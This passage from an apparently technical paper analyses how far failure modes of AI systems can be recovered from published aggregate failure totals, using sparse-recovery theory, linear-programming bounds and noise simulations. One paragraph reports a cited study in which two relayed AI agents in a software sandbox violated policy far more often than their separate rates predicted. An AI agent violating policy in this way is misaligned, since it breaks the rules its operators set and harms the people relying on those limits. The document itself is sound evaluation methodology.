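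The amount of computation barely depends on the size of the catalogue, because the algorithm never lists the candidates and tests at most 2^K sums for each total. With the 720 two-way totals of the ten-attribute catalogue and five modes, that is about 23,000 sums, compared with roughly 10^28 sets of five candidates. The 2^K factor becomes a problem only when there are many modes. At K = 40, the same calculation could require about 8 × 10^14 sums.

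Jagabathula and Shah write that the algorithm detects when the conditions do not hold and aborts, but it can do this only when the totals lead to a contradiction. The four-mode example has totals of 0.3 (T1), 0.4 (L2), 0.6 (L1), 0.7 (T2) and 1.0 overall. The algorithm creates modes of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, then treats 0.7 as 0.3 + 0.4. This assigns the first mode to two tasks and the third to none, so the output is visibly wrong. The five-mode list with the same totals as the running example also breaks the witness condition, but those totals lead to no contradiction, so the algorithm would return the three-mode list without aborting.

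Step 2 also requires exact equality, which may not hold when the data are rounded or the counts are small whole numbers. Farias and colleagues designed a version for rankings that tolerates errors. Suppose some list of K rankings, each with a witness, matches the data to within ε. Their method finds a list that matches every total to within 2ε. Its running time grows like exp(K log n), where n is the number of items, compared with exp(K n log n) for an exhaustive search. But the new list can have on the order of K log n/ε² rankings. For K = 3, n = 10 and ε = 0.1, that expression is about 690. A list that long may predict totals well, but it does not identify three causes.

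### What the proof needs from rankings

Jagabathula and Shah's Theorem III.1 is the guarantee given earlier that, under the two conditions, the true list is the only solution of the ℓ0 problem and the sparsest-fit algorithm finds it. The claim that the algorithm finds the list holds for any collection of positive numbers and any sums of them, because the argument about sorting and testing doesn't involve rankings.

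The first half, uniqueness, does use a property of rankings to show that a rival list must have the same sum as the true one. Each ranking puts every item in exactly one position, so it counts towards exactly n of the n² totals. The totals therefore add up to n times the sum of the sizes. Failure modes behave the same way if the evaluation has a full breakdown for each of d attributes, because each mode then counts towards exactly d one-way totals.

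This step fails when slices overlap. Suppose an evaluation reports only that failures on prompts with an image make up 0.3% of the test and failures on long prompts make up 0.5%. The true modes are short prompts with an image (0.3%) and long prompts without one (0.5%). Both of the theorem's conditions hold, and the algorithm returns the true list. But two other modes fit the reported figures equally well: long prompts with an image (0.3%) and long prompts without one (0.2%). Publishing the overall failure rate would distinguish the two lists, since it is 0.8% for the first and 0.5% for the second.

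### How many random rankings the algorithm can recover

To find out how restrictive the conditions are, Jagabathula and Shah draw K rankings of n items at random and give each a random size from a continuous range. An exact coincidence among such sizes has probability zero, so only the witness condition can fail. Theorem III.3 shows that, with totals for single items and positions, the algorithm recovers the whole list with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, provided that

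K ≤ (1 − ε) n log n

for some fixed ε > 0, where log is the natural logarithm. For 100 items, n log n is about 460.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. A ranking's placement of an item is a witness if none of the other K − 1 rankings puts that item in the same position, which has probability (1 − 1/n)^(K−1). With 100 items and 230 rankings, this probability is about 0.10, so a ranking has about ten witnesses on average among its 100 placements. If the placements were independent, a given ranking would have no witness with probability about 0.00003, and the chance that at least one of the 230 rankings had none would be about 0.6%.

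More detailed totals make it possible to recover longer lists. If each total gives the proportion of people who put a certain set of m items into a certain set of m positions, the threshold in Theorem III.4 is (1 − ε) n^m log n / m!. For pairs among 100 items, n² log n / 2 is about 23,000. Theorems III.5 and III.6 extend the result to totals that cover larger groups of items. If D is the number of ways to divide the items into such groups, the threshold is (1 − ε) D log log D when the groups grow slowly with n, and in general a power of D. The exponent falls from about 1 to about ½ as each total covers more of the ranking. When every complete ranking has its own total, a witness is missing only if the same ranking comes up twice. As in the birthday problem, that becomes likely at around √D draws.

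Theorem III.7 gives a limit that applies to every algorithm, however slow. Here the sizes are whole numbers from 1 to T. For single items and positions, the probability of error stays above some fixed positive value for large n if

K ≥ (3n / log n) × log(max(n / log n, T)).

The theorem states a constant of 3, but its proof gives 4. The proof compares the number of possible lists, (n!)^K, with the amount of information that n² whole-number totals can carry. When there are too many lists, some must share the same totals.

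For small T the limit is roughly 3n, which for large n is lower than the n log n recoverable under Theorem III.3. The two results do not conflict, because Theorem III.3 assumes sizes with unlimited decimal places, which carry a great deal of information. By the same counting, recovering 460 rankings of 100 items would require sizes that can take tens of thousands of different values. An evaluation in which a failure mode accounts for 21 or 50 prompts is far less precise than that.

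### Why attribute tables do worse

The thresholds for rankings also depend on each ranking having many chances of a witness. A ranking of 100 items has 100 chances, and another random ranking spoils each one with probability only 1/100. A failure mode defined by d attributes has only d chances under one-way totals. If each attribute has q equally likely values, another random mode spoils each chance with probability 1/q.

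Suppose K failure modes occur, with every attribute value drawn independently. For a given mode and attribute, the probability that none of the other K − 1 modes has the same value is (1 − 1/q)^(K−1). The mode lacks a witness if this fails for all d attributes, and the attributes are independent, so the expected number of modes without a witness is

K × (1 − (1 − 1/q)^(K−1))^d.

If the attributes have different numbers of values, the power becomes a product with one factor per attribute. The table gives the result for the ten-attribute catalogue and for the earlier evaluation with 10 languages, 20 tasks and 5 risk categories.

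| Modes that occur, K | Expected without a witness: 10 attributes with 4 values each | Expected without a witness: 10 languages, 20 tasks, 5 risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 7.8 | 3.2 |

The condition almost always holds with three modes and usually holds with five. With eight, one or two modes will typically lack a witness, so the theorem does not apply. The true list may still be the only one that fits, as in the earlier example with two-way totals, but the sparsest-fit algorithm cannot find it because the size of a mode without a witness may not appear among the totals.

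Adding attributes helps little. With ten attributes of four values each, the average number of witnesses per mode falls to one when nine modes occur. With twenty such attributes, this happens at about eleven modes. Finer attributes help much more. With ten attributes of 40 values each, the average would fall to one at about 92 modes. Two-way totals would also help much more. With the original ten attributes of four values, each mode counts towards 45 two-way totals, and another random mode shares any given one with probability 1/16, so the average stays above one until about 60 modes occur.

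Real failures are unlikely to be so evenly scattered, and when modes share a weak language, that language's total can't serve as a witness for any of them. If all the modes in the ten-attribute catalogue have the same values on five attributes and vary randomly on the other five, the expected number of modes without a witness at K = 5 rises from 0.11 to 0.75.

A better algorithm could overcome missing witnesses, but not a lack of information, and the counting argument behind Theorem III.7 also applies to attribute tables. If a test on the ten-attribute catalogue produces exactly 100 failures, each attribute can divide them among its four values in 176,851 ways, so there are at most 176,851^10, or about 3 × 10^52, different sets of one-way totals. There are about 4.4 × 10^53 sets of ten modes. An algorithm can return only one answer for each set of totals, so if every set of ten modes is equally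 likely, no algorithm can name all ten correctly more than 7% of the time. With 1,000 failures, the same problem arises at sixteen modes, where the limit is about 17%.

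## Theory: the ℓ1 relaxation and what a linear programme can prove

Most research on sparse recovery replaces the search for the shortest list with the ℓ1 problem, which looks for the list with the smallest sum of absolute values and needs only a linear programme. This rarely helps with failure totals, because every list that fits the totals usually has the same sum. A linear programme can still put firm limits on the share of any single failure mode.

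### Why a small sum often means a short list

Suppose one measurement gives x1 + 2x2 = 2. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm, |x1| + |x2|, gives x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, because a unit of x2 contributes twice as much to the measurement as a unit of x1 but adds the same amount to the norm. Minimizing the sum of squares instead gives x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.8, so both unknowns are nonzero.

The lists that satisfy y = Ax and x ≥ 0 form a region with flat sides, and the sum reaches its minimum at a corner of that region. A corner has at most as many nonzero entries as there are independent measurements, the same limit that Carathéodory's theorem gave earlier. *A Fast Coordinate Descent Method for High-Dimensional Non-Negative Least Squares* (2024) proves a similar limit for totals that do not fit exactly. Among the nonnegative lists with a given sum that come closest to the data, at least one has at most one more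 positive entry than there are independent measurements.

The list with the smallest sum is not always the shortest. *Sparse Recovery via Partial Regularization* (Lu and Li, 2015) gives four equations in five unknowns whose solutions are (t, t, 1 − t, 2 − t, 3 − t) for any t. The shortest solution, at t = 0, has three nonzero entries that add up to 6, but the ℓ1 answer, at t = 1, has four that add up to 5.

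### Guarantees for random measurements

Two conditions on A rule out such failures. One is the *restricted nullspace condition* of order K, which applies to every nonzero z in the null space of A, meaning every nonzero change that leaves all the measurements the same. For any K positions, the absolute values of z at those positions must add up to less than the sum of its absolute values at all other positions.

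This condition is enough for recovery. If the true list x has K nonzero entries, any other list with the same measurements is x + z for some nonzero z in the null space. Where x is nonzero, adding z lowers the sum of absolute values by at most the sum of z's absolute values over those entries. Everywhere else x is zero, so adding z raises the sum by the total of z's absolute values there. The condition says that this increase is larger than the largest possible decrease, so x has the smallest sum. Jagabathula and Shah note that the condition is also necessary for the ℓ1 problem to recover every K-sparse list.

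The second condition, the *restricted isometry property*, is stronger than necessary but often easier to prove for random matrices. Let ‖x‖² be the sum of the squared entries of x. The restricted isometry constant δ_K is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most K nonzero entries. If the constant is small enough for lists of about 2K entries, any two different K-sparse lists produce clearly different measurements, and the ℓ1 problem finds the right one.

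Random matrices meet these conditions with few rows. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection*, summarize the standard result that about K log(N/K) random measurements allow exact recovery by ℓ1 minimization. For N = 10,000 and K = 5, that is about 38, before multiplying by a constant. Kueng and Jung (2016), in *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements*, prove that a matrix of independent random zeros and ones satisfies a nullspace condition with a number of rows of the same order. Laboratories that choose their own groupings can use such a matrix.

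Published totals group the modes by attribute, which violates both conditions. In the swap between two languages and two tasks, the two gains are as large as the two losses, so the restricted nullspace condition fails at K = 2. The swap z has four nonzero entries and changes no total, so Az = 0 and δ_4 is at least 1 however we scale the matrix. When all t-way totals are published, the even-odd pattern violates the nullspace condition at K = 2^t.

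Adding more statistics of the same kind does not make the condition hold. In the catalogue of ten attributes with four values each, K log(N/K) is about 50 for K = 4. The two-way totals provide 436 independent numbers, but the condition still fails.

### The same sum for every answer

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values, so for nonnegative shares it is their sum, which is the overall failure rate. If the evaluation publishes that rate, every list of shares that fits the published statistics has the same ℓ1 norm, so minimising the norm does not rule any of them out.

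In the running example, L3 has no failures, which leaves six possible modes. The share of (L1,T1) can be anything from 0 to 0.21%, and the share of (L1,T2) anything from 0 to 0.50%. Once we choose these two numbers, the totals fix the other four. The consistent lists therefore form a rectangle with four corners:

| Failure mode | Truth (%) | Corner B (%) | Corner C (%) | Corner D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
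| L1,T1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| L1,T2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| L1,T3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| L2,T1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| L2,T2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L2,T3 | 1.37 | 1.16 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Sum | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

Every point in the rectangle, including its four corners, is an optimal solution of the ℓ1 problem. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programmes, would return one of the corners, and which one could depend on details such as the order of the columns. An interior-point method would typically return a list from the middle of the rectangle, with failures in all six modes.

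Leaving out the overall rate makes no difference if the evaluation has a full breakdown by at least one attribute, since that breakdown adds up to the overall rate. The sum of the shares can vary only when slices overlap or leave some prompts out, and then minimising it can favour the wrong list. This is because a mode that counts towards several statistics accounts for more of the data with the same addition to the sum. In the earlier example of prompts with an image and long prompts, the ℓ1 problem ranks the rival list above the true one because its shares add up to 0.5% rather than 0.8%.

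Jagabathula and Shah prove in Theorem III.2 that this ambiguity is normal for rankings. If a distribution consists of two or more random rankings, the probability that another distribution has the same totals and the same ℓ1 norm approaches 1 as the number of items grows, unless the data contain the share of every complete ranking.

The proof generalizes the swap. Any ranking can be rearranged into any other, and the rearrangement splits into cycles, which are groups of items that trade positions only among themselves. If there are at least two cycles, applying one of them to the first ranking and undoing it in the second gives two new rankings that together put the same items in the same positions as the old pair. We can then move the smaller of the two original weights from the old pair to the new pair without changing any total. By the formula in the proof, this is impossible for about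 2.7% of random pairs of rankings of 100 items.

Any two failure modes that differ in at least two attributes allow the same exchange under one-way totals. In the running example, swapping the tasks of (L1,T1) and (L2,T3) for 0.21% of the prompts turns the true list into corner B. The probability that two random modes from the ten-attribute catalogue differ in fewer than two attributes is only about 0.00003, so with one-way totals the ℓ1 problem almost never has a unique answer, even if only two modes occur. In that case, a search for the fewest modes would identify both if their sizes differ.

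### Weights and other repairs

Another convex objective would not solve the problem. Li and Rangapuram (2016), in *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints*, show that no convex penalty can promote sparsity among nonnegative lists with a fixed sum. If a penalty treats all modes alike, reshuffling the shares among them does not change its value. The average of all the reshuffled lists spreads the failures evenly over the catalogue. Because the penalty is convex, its value for this average is at most its value for the original list, so minimising it never favours a sparse list over the even one.

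Li and Rangapuram propose penalties that reward concentration instead, based on the negative or the inverse of the sum of squares. This works in the running example because the true list has the largest sum of squares of all consistent lists (2.17, against 1.68, 1.30 and 1.23 at the other corners). But in the earlier four-mode example, with true shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, these penalties select the second rival, whose sum of squares is 0.46, over the truth, whose sum is 0.30.

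A weighted ℓ1 problem multiplies each share by a weight before adding them up. This breaks the tie, but the answer then depends on the weights. In the running example, the true list is the only solution only if the weights of (L1,T1) and (L2,T3) add up to less than those of (L1,T3) and (L2,T1), and the weights of (L1,T2) and (L2,T3) add up to less than those of (L1,T3) and (L2,T2). An analyst who does not already suspect certain modes has to derive the weights from the totals.

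The relaxed problem in branch and bound does that, weighting each mode by 1 divided by the smallest total that includes it. It recovered the true list in the running example but not in the four-mode example. Other weights would do no better there, because the consistent lists form a line segment between the two rivals with the true list in its interior, and a weighted sum can have a unique minimum only at an end of the segment.

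Reweighted ℓ1 methods solve the problem repeatedly. After each round they set every mode's weight to 1/(share + ε), where ε is a small constant, to penalise small shares more heavily. Whether they succeed depends on the starting point. In the running example with ε = 0.01 percentage points, the method reaches the true list in one step from the middle of the rectangle. From corner B it never moves, because the absent mode (L1,T1) now has a weight of 100. Raising ε to 1 percentage point lets the method leave corner B but not corner D.

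Lu and Li leave out the r largest entries and minimize the sum of the rest. With r = 2, this finds the shortest solution of their five-variable example. In the running example with r = 3, the true list is the only consistent one that leaves a remainder of zero. But choosing r amounts to guessing K, and the objective is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a list that is only locally best. Lu and Li prove that, for a class of these penalties, every global minimum is a sparsest solution. An analyst who finds a global minimum therefore gets the same answer as from the ℓ0 search, which is wrong when the true list is not the shortest.

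### Correlated measurements and noise

The *Lasso*, a common version of the ℓ1 method for noisy data, minimizes the squared misfit to the data plus a multiple of the ℓ1 norm. It does not force the shares to add up exactly to the published rate, so its objective can distinguish between lists. But it has trouble when an absent mode resembles a mixture of modes that occur.

Chen and colleagues list an *irrepresentability condition* among those under which the Lasso selects the correct entries. For nonnegative lists, the condition is that when we approximate the column of each absent mode as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the columns of the occurring modes, the weights add up to less than 1. In the running example, the best approximation to the column of (L1,T3) gives weights of 4/13 to (L1,T1), 4/13 to (L1,T2) and 6/13 to (L2,T3). These add up to 14/13, so the condition fails, and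 a Lasso restricted to nonnegative shares will never return exactly the three true modes, whatever the penalty.

A more ambitious repair, *preconditioning*, changes the coordinates to undo the correlations before applying the ℓ1 method. Weighting individual modes is a simple special case. Kelner, Koehler and colleagues (2022) show in *Lower Bounds on Randomly Preconditioned Lasso via Robust Sparse Designs* that preconditioning cannot work in general. They study measurements whose coefficients come from a Gaussian distribution with known correlations between the unknowns. An exhaustive search needs only about K log N such measurements, whatever the correlations. The ℓ1 method needs a similar number if the correlations are mild, but can fail if they are strong.

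The paper constructs a single set of correlations, and a single way of generating sparse lists, that make the preconditioned Lasso fail under any invertible change of coordinates, even a random one, with a probability that approaches 1 unless the number of measurements grows in proportion to N. With N independent measurements, ordinary linear algebra could find the answer without assuming sparsity. The theorem does not cover attribute tables, but it gives an analyst little reason to expect that a clever choice of weights or coordinates will always make the ℓ1 method work.

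Kelner and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for designed measurements, where each measurement groups a small random selection of the unknowns. If an adversary then deletes b of the measurements, at most 2b entries of a sparse list become unidentifiable, provided b is not too large. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve this, and nobody has yet found one.

Noise makes it harder to identify the nonzero entries than to approximate the list as a whole. Chen and colleagues study how many measurements it takes to find all k nonzero entries among d unknowns when each nonzero entry is large enough to stand out from the noise. If the true list and the noise are independent of the random measurement matrix, about k log d measurements are enough. If they can depend on the matrix, every algorithm needs at least on the order of k² measurements, and k² log(d/k) are enough.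 For 50 nonzero entries among 10,000, k log d is about 460 and k² is 2,500, before constants. If the aim is only a small total squared error, about k log d measurements are enough in both cases.

These numbers apply to random matrices, so we cannot use them to decide how many totals an evaluation should publish. The distinction between the two cases still matters, because it would be hard to justify treating the failures as independent of the groupings. Testers group results by language and task because they expect performance to vary with both, and a system's weaknesses may well vary with them too.

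### When non-negativity alone settles the answer

When the overall rate is known, the ℓ1 problem reliably returns the true list only if no other nonnegative list fits. As in the earlier argument for t-way totals, this holds for every list of K modes if every nonzero change in the null space lowers the entries for more than K modes.

Totals over random groupings can determine a long nonnegative list with few nonzero entries. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) considers random zero-one matrices whose number of rows is a fixed fraction of the list's length, N. With high probability, every nonzero change to the list that preserves the totals reduces at least γN entries, for some constant γ > 0, so any nonnegative list with fewer than γN nonzero entries is the only one that fits. Kueng and Jung extend this result to noisy data and show that nonnegative least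 squares, with no ℓ1 term, recovers the list approximately. With t-way totals instead of random groupings, some changes that preserve the totals reduce only 2^t entries.

Many lists are easier to recover than this worst case suggests. Suppose an evaluation publishes all two-way totals, and each failure mode that occurs has an attribute value that no other occurring mode shares. Then the totals determine the whole list, without any assumption about sparsity or sizes.

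To see why, suppose only one failure mode involves Swahili, and its task is summarizing. All the Swahili failures concern summarizing, so the two-way totals for Swahili with every other task are zero. The same holds for every other attribute. Since no share can be negative, any list that fits must assign all the Swahili failures to this one mode. Repeating the argument for each mode accounts for the entire overall failure rate, so no other mode can have a positive share.

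The requirement is the same as the unique-witness condition for one-way totals. By the earlier calculation for the ten-attribute catalogue, a random list of five modes contains an average of 0.11 modes without a witness. At least 89% of such lists therefore meet the requirement, although the worst-case guarantee for two-way totals covers only lists of up to three modes. If only some of the modes have a value of their own, the analyst can identify those, subtract them from the totals and check whether any remaining modes now have one.

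The proof depends on totals that are exactly zero. If many modes had a low background rate of failures, those totals would no longer be zero and the proof would not hold.

### Limits on a single failure mode

When several lists fit, a linear programme can still establish what they have in common. The analyst picks a mode j and solves two problems with the same constraints as before:

minimize x_j, and then maximize x_j, subject to Ax = y and x ≥ 0.

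The two answers are the smallest and largest shares that the mode can have in any list that fits the totals, sparse or not. The running example gives these ranges:

| Failure mode | Smallest share (%) | Largest share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L1,T1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| L1,T2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| L1,T3 | 0 | 0.71 |
| L2,T1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| L2,T2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| L2,T3 | 0.66 | 1.37 |

All three modes in L3 have a share of zero. So the totals prove that the system fails on (L2,T3) in at least 66 of the 10,000 prompts. They do not prove that it fails on (L1,T1), although that mode occurs.

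A reader can check the lower limit by hand. Adding the totals for L2 and T3 and subtracting the overall rate gives 1.37 + 1.37 − 2.08 = 0.66. This adds (L2,T3) twice and subtracts it once, so it counts once. Modes that share only its language or only its task cancel out, and modes that share neither are subtracted. The result therefore cannot exceed the true share of (L2,T3). Every limit from a linear programme can be proved this way, with a weighted combination of the published totals.

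For two attributes, these limits are the *Fréchet bounds*, which date from 1951:

max(0, language total + task total − overall rate) ≤ share ≤ min(language total, task total).

With d attributes and only one-way totals, the lower limit becomes the sum of the mode's d totals minus d − 1 times the overall rate, or zero if that is negative. In the ten-attribute catalogue, this limit is above zero only if the mode's ten totals average more than 90% of the overall rate. One-way totals can therefore prove that a dominant mode occurs, but they can hardly ever prove that a rare one does, and for rare modes they mainly give upper limits.

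The limits tighten if the testers publish separate totals for each value of a third attribute. Suppose they report language and task totals within each risk category, and (L1,T1) belongs to category R1 while the other two modes of the running example belong to R2. Every failure in R1 then has language L1 and task T1, so the share of (L1,T1) must be exactly 0.21%. Within R2, the lower limit for (L2,T3) rises from 0.66% to 1.37 + 1.37 − 1.87 = 0.87%.

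*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, uses the same mathematics. Its Proposition G.1.1 concerns two components of a system, such as two agents, that share a state, for example a memory or budget. Separate logs record how often each component fails in each state, but not how often both fail in the same episode. If nothing restricts how the failures depend on each other, the probability of a joint failure can take any value between the Fréchet bounds, calculated within each state and averaged over the states.

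The paper also shows that separate logs determine all the joint probabilities if and only if at most one component's outcome varies in each state that occurs. The proof applies the swap to the joint table of two components that vary. For a table of failures by language and task, the one-way totals therefore determine every mode only if all the failures share one language or one task.

Zhao and colleagues tested two agents in relay in a software sandbox, where the second agent continued in the workspace the first had left. Both agents violated the policy in four times as many relays as expected from multiplying their separate rates. Separate logs that recorded each task's risk class bounded the probability of a joint violation between 0.031 and 0.115. That range is wide, but it does not depend on assuming independence, which would have been badly wrong.

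Limits can also support decisions when the individual modes remain unknown. *A New Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data* (Farias, Jagabathula and Shah, 2009) considers a shop that wants to predict the revenue from a selection of products using partial data on customers' preferences. The paper calculates the lowest expected revenue over all distributions of preference rankings that fit the data. This is a linear programme with N! unknowns, one for each ranking of the N products. Since 20 products already give about 2.4 × 10^18 unknowns, the paper approximates the minimum with a series of improving lower limits.

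Farias and colleagues tested the method on sales simulated from two models of customer choice, both based on Amazon's DVD sales. The worst-case predictions were close to the true revenues under both models, although the method was not given the model that had produced the data. The ten-attribute catalogue is far smaller, with about a million unknowns and 720 two-way totals, and ordinary software should be able to handle it.

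An analyst deciding what to repair could use the same approach. In the running example, eliminating the failures on (L2,T3) would remove at least 0.66 of the 2.08 percentage points, or about 32% of all failures, whichever of the consistent lists is true. The one-way totals do not guarantee any benefit from repairing (L1,T1) alone. Repairing T1 in both L1 and L2 would remove exactly 0.21 percentage points, because every failure on T1 must be in one of those two languages.

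## Simulations and calculations: small counts, noise and inconsistent sources

The theory so far treats the published totals as exact, which is reasonable if they all come from a single run of the evaluation. In the running example, the 71 failures in L1 are the same failures that appear under T1 (21) and T2 (50), so the counts add up exactly even though chance affects them. Recovery concerns the failures that occurred in that run. A second run with new prompts would give somewhat different counts, which would also add up among themselves.

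### Totals from two runs

If a system fails each of n independent prompts with probability p, the observed failure rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5% and n = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points, or seven failures.

Suppose the language totals come from one run and the task totals from another, each with 10,000 new prompts. T1 and T2 were placed in L1 because 0.21 + 0.50 = 0.71, but the two sides of that equation now come from independent counts that each average 71. The difference between the counts has a standard error of about 12 failures (0.12 percentage points), and they will be equal only about 3% of the time.

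The analyst therefore has to accept approximate matches, which means that other lists can also fit the totals. Even if both runs gave exactly the expected counts, L1's 71 failures would exceed T2's 50 by only 1.9 standard errors. L1 might contain only the T2 failures, with the 21 failures on T1 belonging to L2. L2 should then have about 158 failures instead of 137, a gap of 1.2 standard errors. Together the two gaps give a chi-squared statistic of 5.1, below the usual 5% threshold of 6.0. The analyst therefore cannot use the totals to rule out (L2,T1) in place of (L1,T1), the rarest mode. With four times as many prompts in each run, the statistic would be about 20, and the analyst could reject the wrong list.

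### Small counts and rounding

Totals from a single run avoid this problem. However, the guarantee for the sparsest-fit algorithm assumes that no whole-number combination of the sizes is zero, and rare failures produce small counts, which make such combinations likely.

Eight failure modes form 2^8 = 256 subsets, including the empty one. If each mode has at most 20 failures, the total for any subset is a whole number from 0 to 160. There are only 161 such numbers, so at least two subsets must have the same total. Removing the modes they share leaves two separate groups with equal totals, which violates the condition.

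The number of modes at which a coincidence becomes unavoidable grows slowly with the number of failures. By the same argument, it is ten with up to 100 failures per mode and fourteen with up to 1,000. Coincidences often appear with far fewer modes. If each mode is equally likely to have any number of failures from 1 to 20, three modes have a 21% chance that two counts are equal or that one is the sum of the other two. With five modes, the chance that at least two counts are equal is 42%.

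Recovery is sometimes possible even when one mode's count happens to equal the sum of two others. Suppose (L1,T1) has 5 failures, (L2,T2) has 7 and (L3,T3) has 12. The sparsest-fit algorithm opens modes of 5 and 7, then treats each total of 12 as 5 + 7 instead of opening the third mode. When it reaches the overall count of 24, it opens a mode that belongs to no language or task, so the output is visibly wrong. An ℓ0 search still finds the true list, because three modes must pair each language with one task and the sizes allow only one pairing. If two of the sizes were equal, more than one pairing would fit and the ℓ0 search would have a tie.

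Rounding creates more coincidences. In a test of 10,000 prompts, rounding shares to one decimal place turns every count from 1 to 20 failures into 0.0%, 0.1% or 0.2%. A printed total of 0.0% can include as many as four failures, so it no longer rules out the modes that count towards it. Rounded shares may also stop adding up to the rounded total. They happen to add up in the running example (0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7), but shares of 0.24% and 0.54% would appear as 0.2% and 0.5% with a total of 0.8%.

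Replacing each equation with a range solves this. A printed 1.4% means a share between 1.35% and 1.45%. Rounding every total in the running example to one decimal place lowers the smallest possible share of (L2,T3) from 0.66% to 0.55%, because L2 and T3 could each be as low as 1.35% and the overall rate as high as 2.15%.

Rounding failure rates within slices does less damage than rounding shares. L1 has 2,000 prompts, so an error of 0.05 percentage points in its rate is one failure. For a slice with fewer than 1,000 prompts, a rate given to one decimal place determines the count exactly, so 3.6% of 500 prompts means 18 failures. An analyst who knows the slice sizes should therefore convert the rates back into whole-number counts first.

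### How ℓ0 and ℓ1 compare in noisy simulations

Most simulations that compare ℓ0 and ℓ1 under noise come from regression, where the aim is to predict an outcome from a few of many candidate variables. The observations correspond to our totals and the variables to our failure modes.

In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) used integer programming to find the k variables with the best least-squares fit. They compared this ℓ0 method with the Lasso and other methods on simulated data. One case had 500 observations and 100 candidate variables, ten of which mattered. Other cases had only 30 to 50 observations and 1,000 to 2,000 candidates. The ℓ0 method came closer to the correct set of variables in all of their examples. When a variable that mattered closely resembled one that did not, the Lasso tended to include both, though it predicted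 slightly better than ℓ0 in some of the noisiest examples.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, thought these tests had too little noise. By their account, the earlier study used signal-to-noise ratios (the variance that the true variables explain divided by the variance of the noise) of about 2 to 10. At a ratio of 1, a perfect model explains half the variance, and they considered it rare to explain that much in noisy observational data. They tried ten ratios from 0.05 to 6 and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The first two crossing points in the table are for moderately correlated variables with equal effects.

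| Observations | Candidates | Variables that matter | Ratio above which ℓ0 predicts better than the Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | about 1.22 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | about 0.42 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | often none up to 6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | often none up to 6 |

The last two rows are most like failure totals because they have far more candidates than observations, but their results are the least certain. Hastie and colleagues gave the solver three minutes for each number of variables, and with 1,000 candidates it proved fewer than two of every 50 answers optimal. Bertsimas and colleagues had allowed about an hour for problems of that kind. The best method overall was a *relaxed Lasso*, which averages the Lasso's estimates with an ordinary least-squares fit on the variables it selected. All of these comparisons are based on how well the methods predict, and Hastie and colleagues note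 that the results might differ if methods were scored on finding the right variables.

*Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains the pattern mathematically. It defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the typical size of a nonzero entry divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so we cannot compare it directly with the ratios above. For k nonzero entries among p candidates, the behaviour changes when this ratio is of the order of √log(p/k). Well below that level, the worst-case squared error of the ℓ0 method becomes arbitrarily many times larger than the best achievable. In simulations with 75 observations and 75 or 150 candidates, ℓ0 had the smallest error when noise was very low, but deteriorated quickly as noise increased.

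Ghosh and colleagues found that ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared coefficients and gives every candidate a nonzero estimate, performed best where the noise was highest. By their measure, estimating zero for every candidate was almost as good there. Neither estimate is much help in finding failure modes, because neither distinguishes them from the other candidates.

*Prompts to Proxies* (2025) studies small groups of language-model agents that together imitate human preferences. One simulation tested whether a constrained Lasso could identify the three agents, out of ten candidates, that had contributed to the data. It did better with more observations per candidate. With few observations, it tended to pick a combination that explained the data, whether or not those agents had contributed. The default setting had 1.2 observations per candidate, whereas the evaluation with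 10 languages, 20 tasks and 5 risk categories has 35 one-way totals for 1,000 modes, or 0.035 per candidate.

Whether rare failures resemble the quiet or the noisy end of these simulations depends on where the totals come from. Unrounded totals from one run have no noise at all, which favours ℓ0. Now suppose that each of the three breakdowns in this evaluation comes from a separate run with 10,000 prompts and 500 failures. An average language has 50 failures, an average task 25 and an average risk category 100, with standard errors of about 7, 5 and 10. If we divide each total by its standard error, a mode with f failures has a combined signal of

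f × √(1/50 + 1/25 + 1/100) ≈ 0.26f.

This is 1.3 for a mode with five failures, 2.6 for ten and 5.3 for twenty. For five modes among 1,000 candidates, √log(p/k) is 2.3. A mode with five failures is therefore in the noisy range, and one with twenty is probably above it. The comparison is rough and probably optimistic, because the theory assumes random measurements, which distinguish modes better than attribute totals do.

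### False positives from automated judges

Many evaluations use a language model to judge whether each answer is a failure. If the judge wrongly marks even a small fraction of good answers as failures, these false positives can outnumber the real failures from a rare mode. A larger test reduces sampling error but doesn't solve this problem, because the number of false positives grows with the test.

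Suppose the judge in the running example catches every real failure but also flags 1% of the good answers. The 9,792 good answers then produce about 98 false failures, compared with 21 real ones in (L1,T1). If the three tasks are equally common and the false failures follow the number of good answers in each slice, the counts change as follows:

| Total | Real failures | False failures | Published count |
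|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 71 | 19 | 90 |
| L2 | 137 | 49 | 186 |
| L3 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| T1 | 21 | 33 | 54 |
| T2 | 50 | 33 | 83 |
| T3 | 137 | 32 | 169 |
| Overall | 208 | 98 | 306 |

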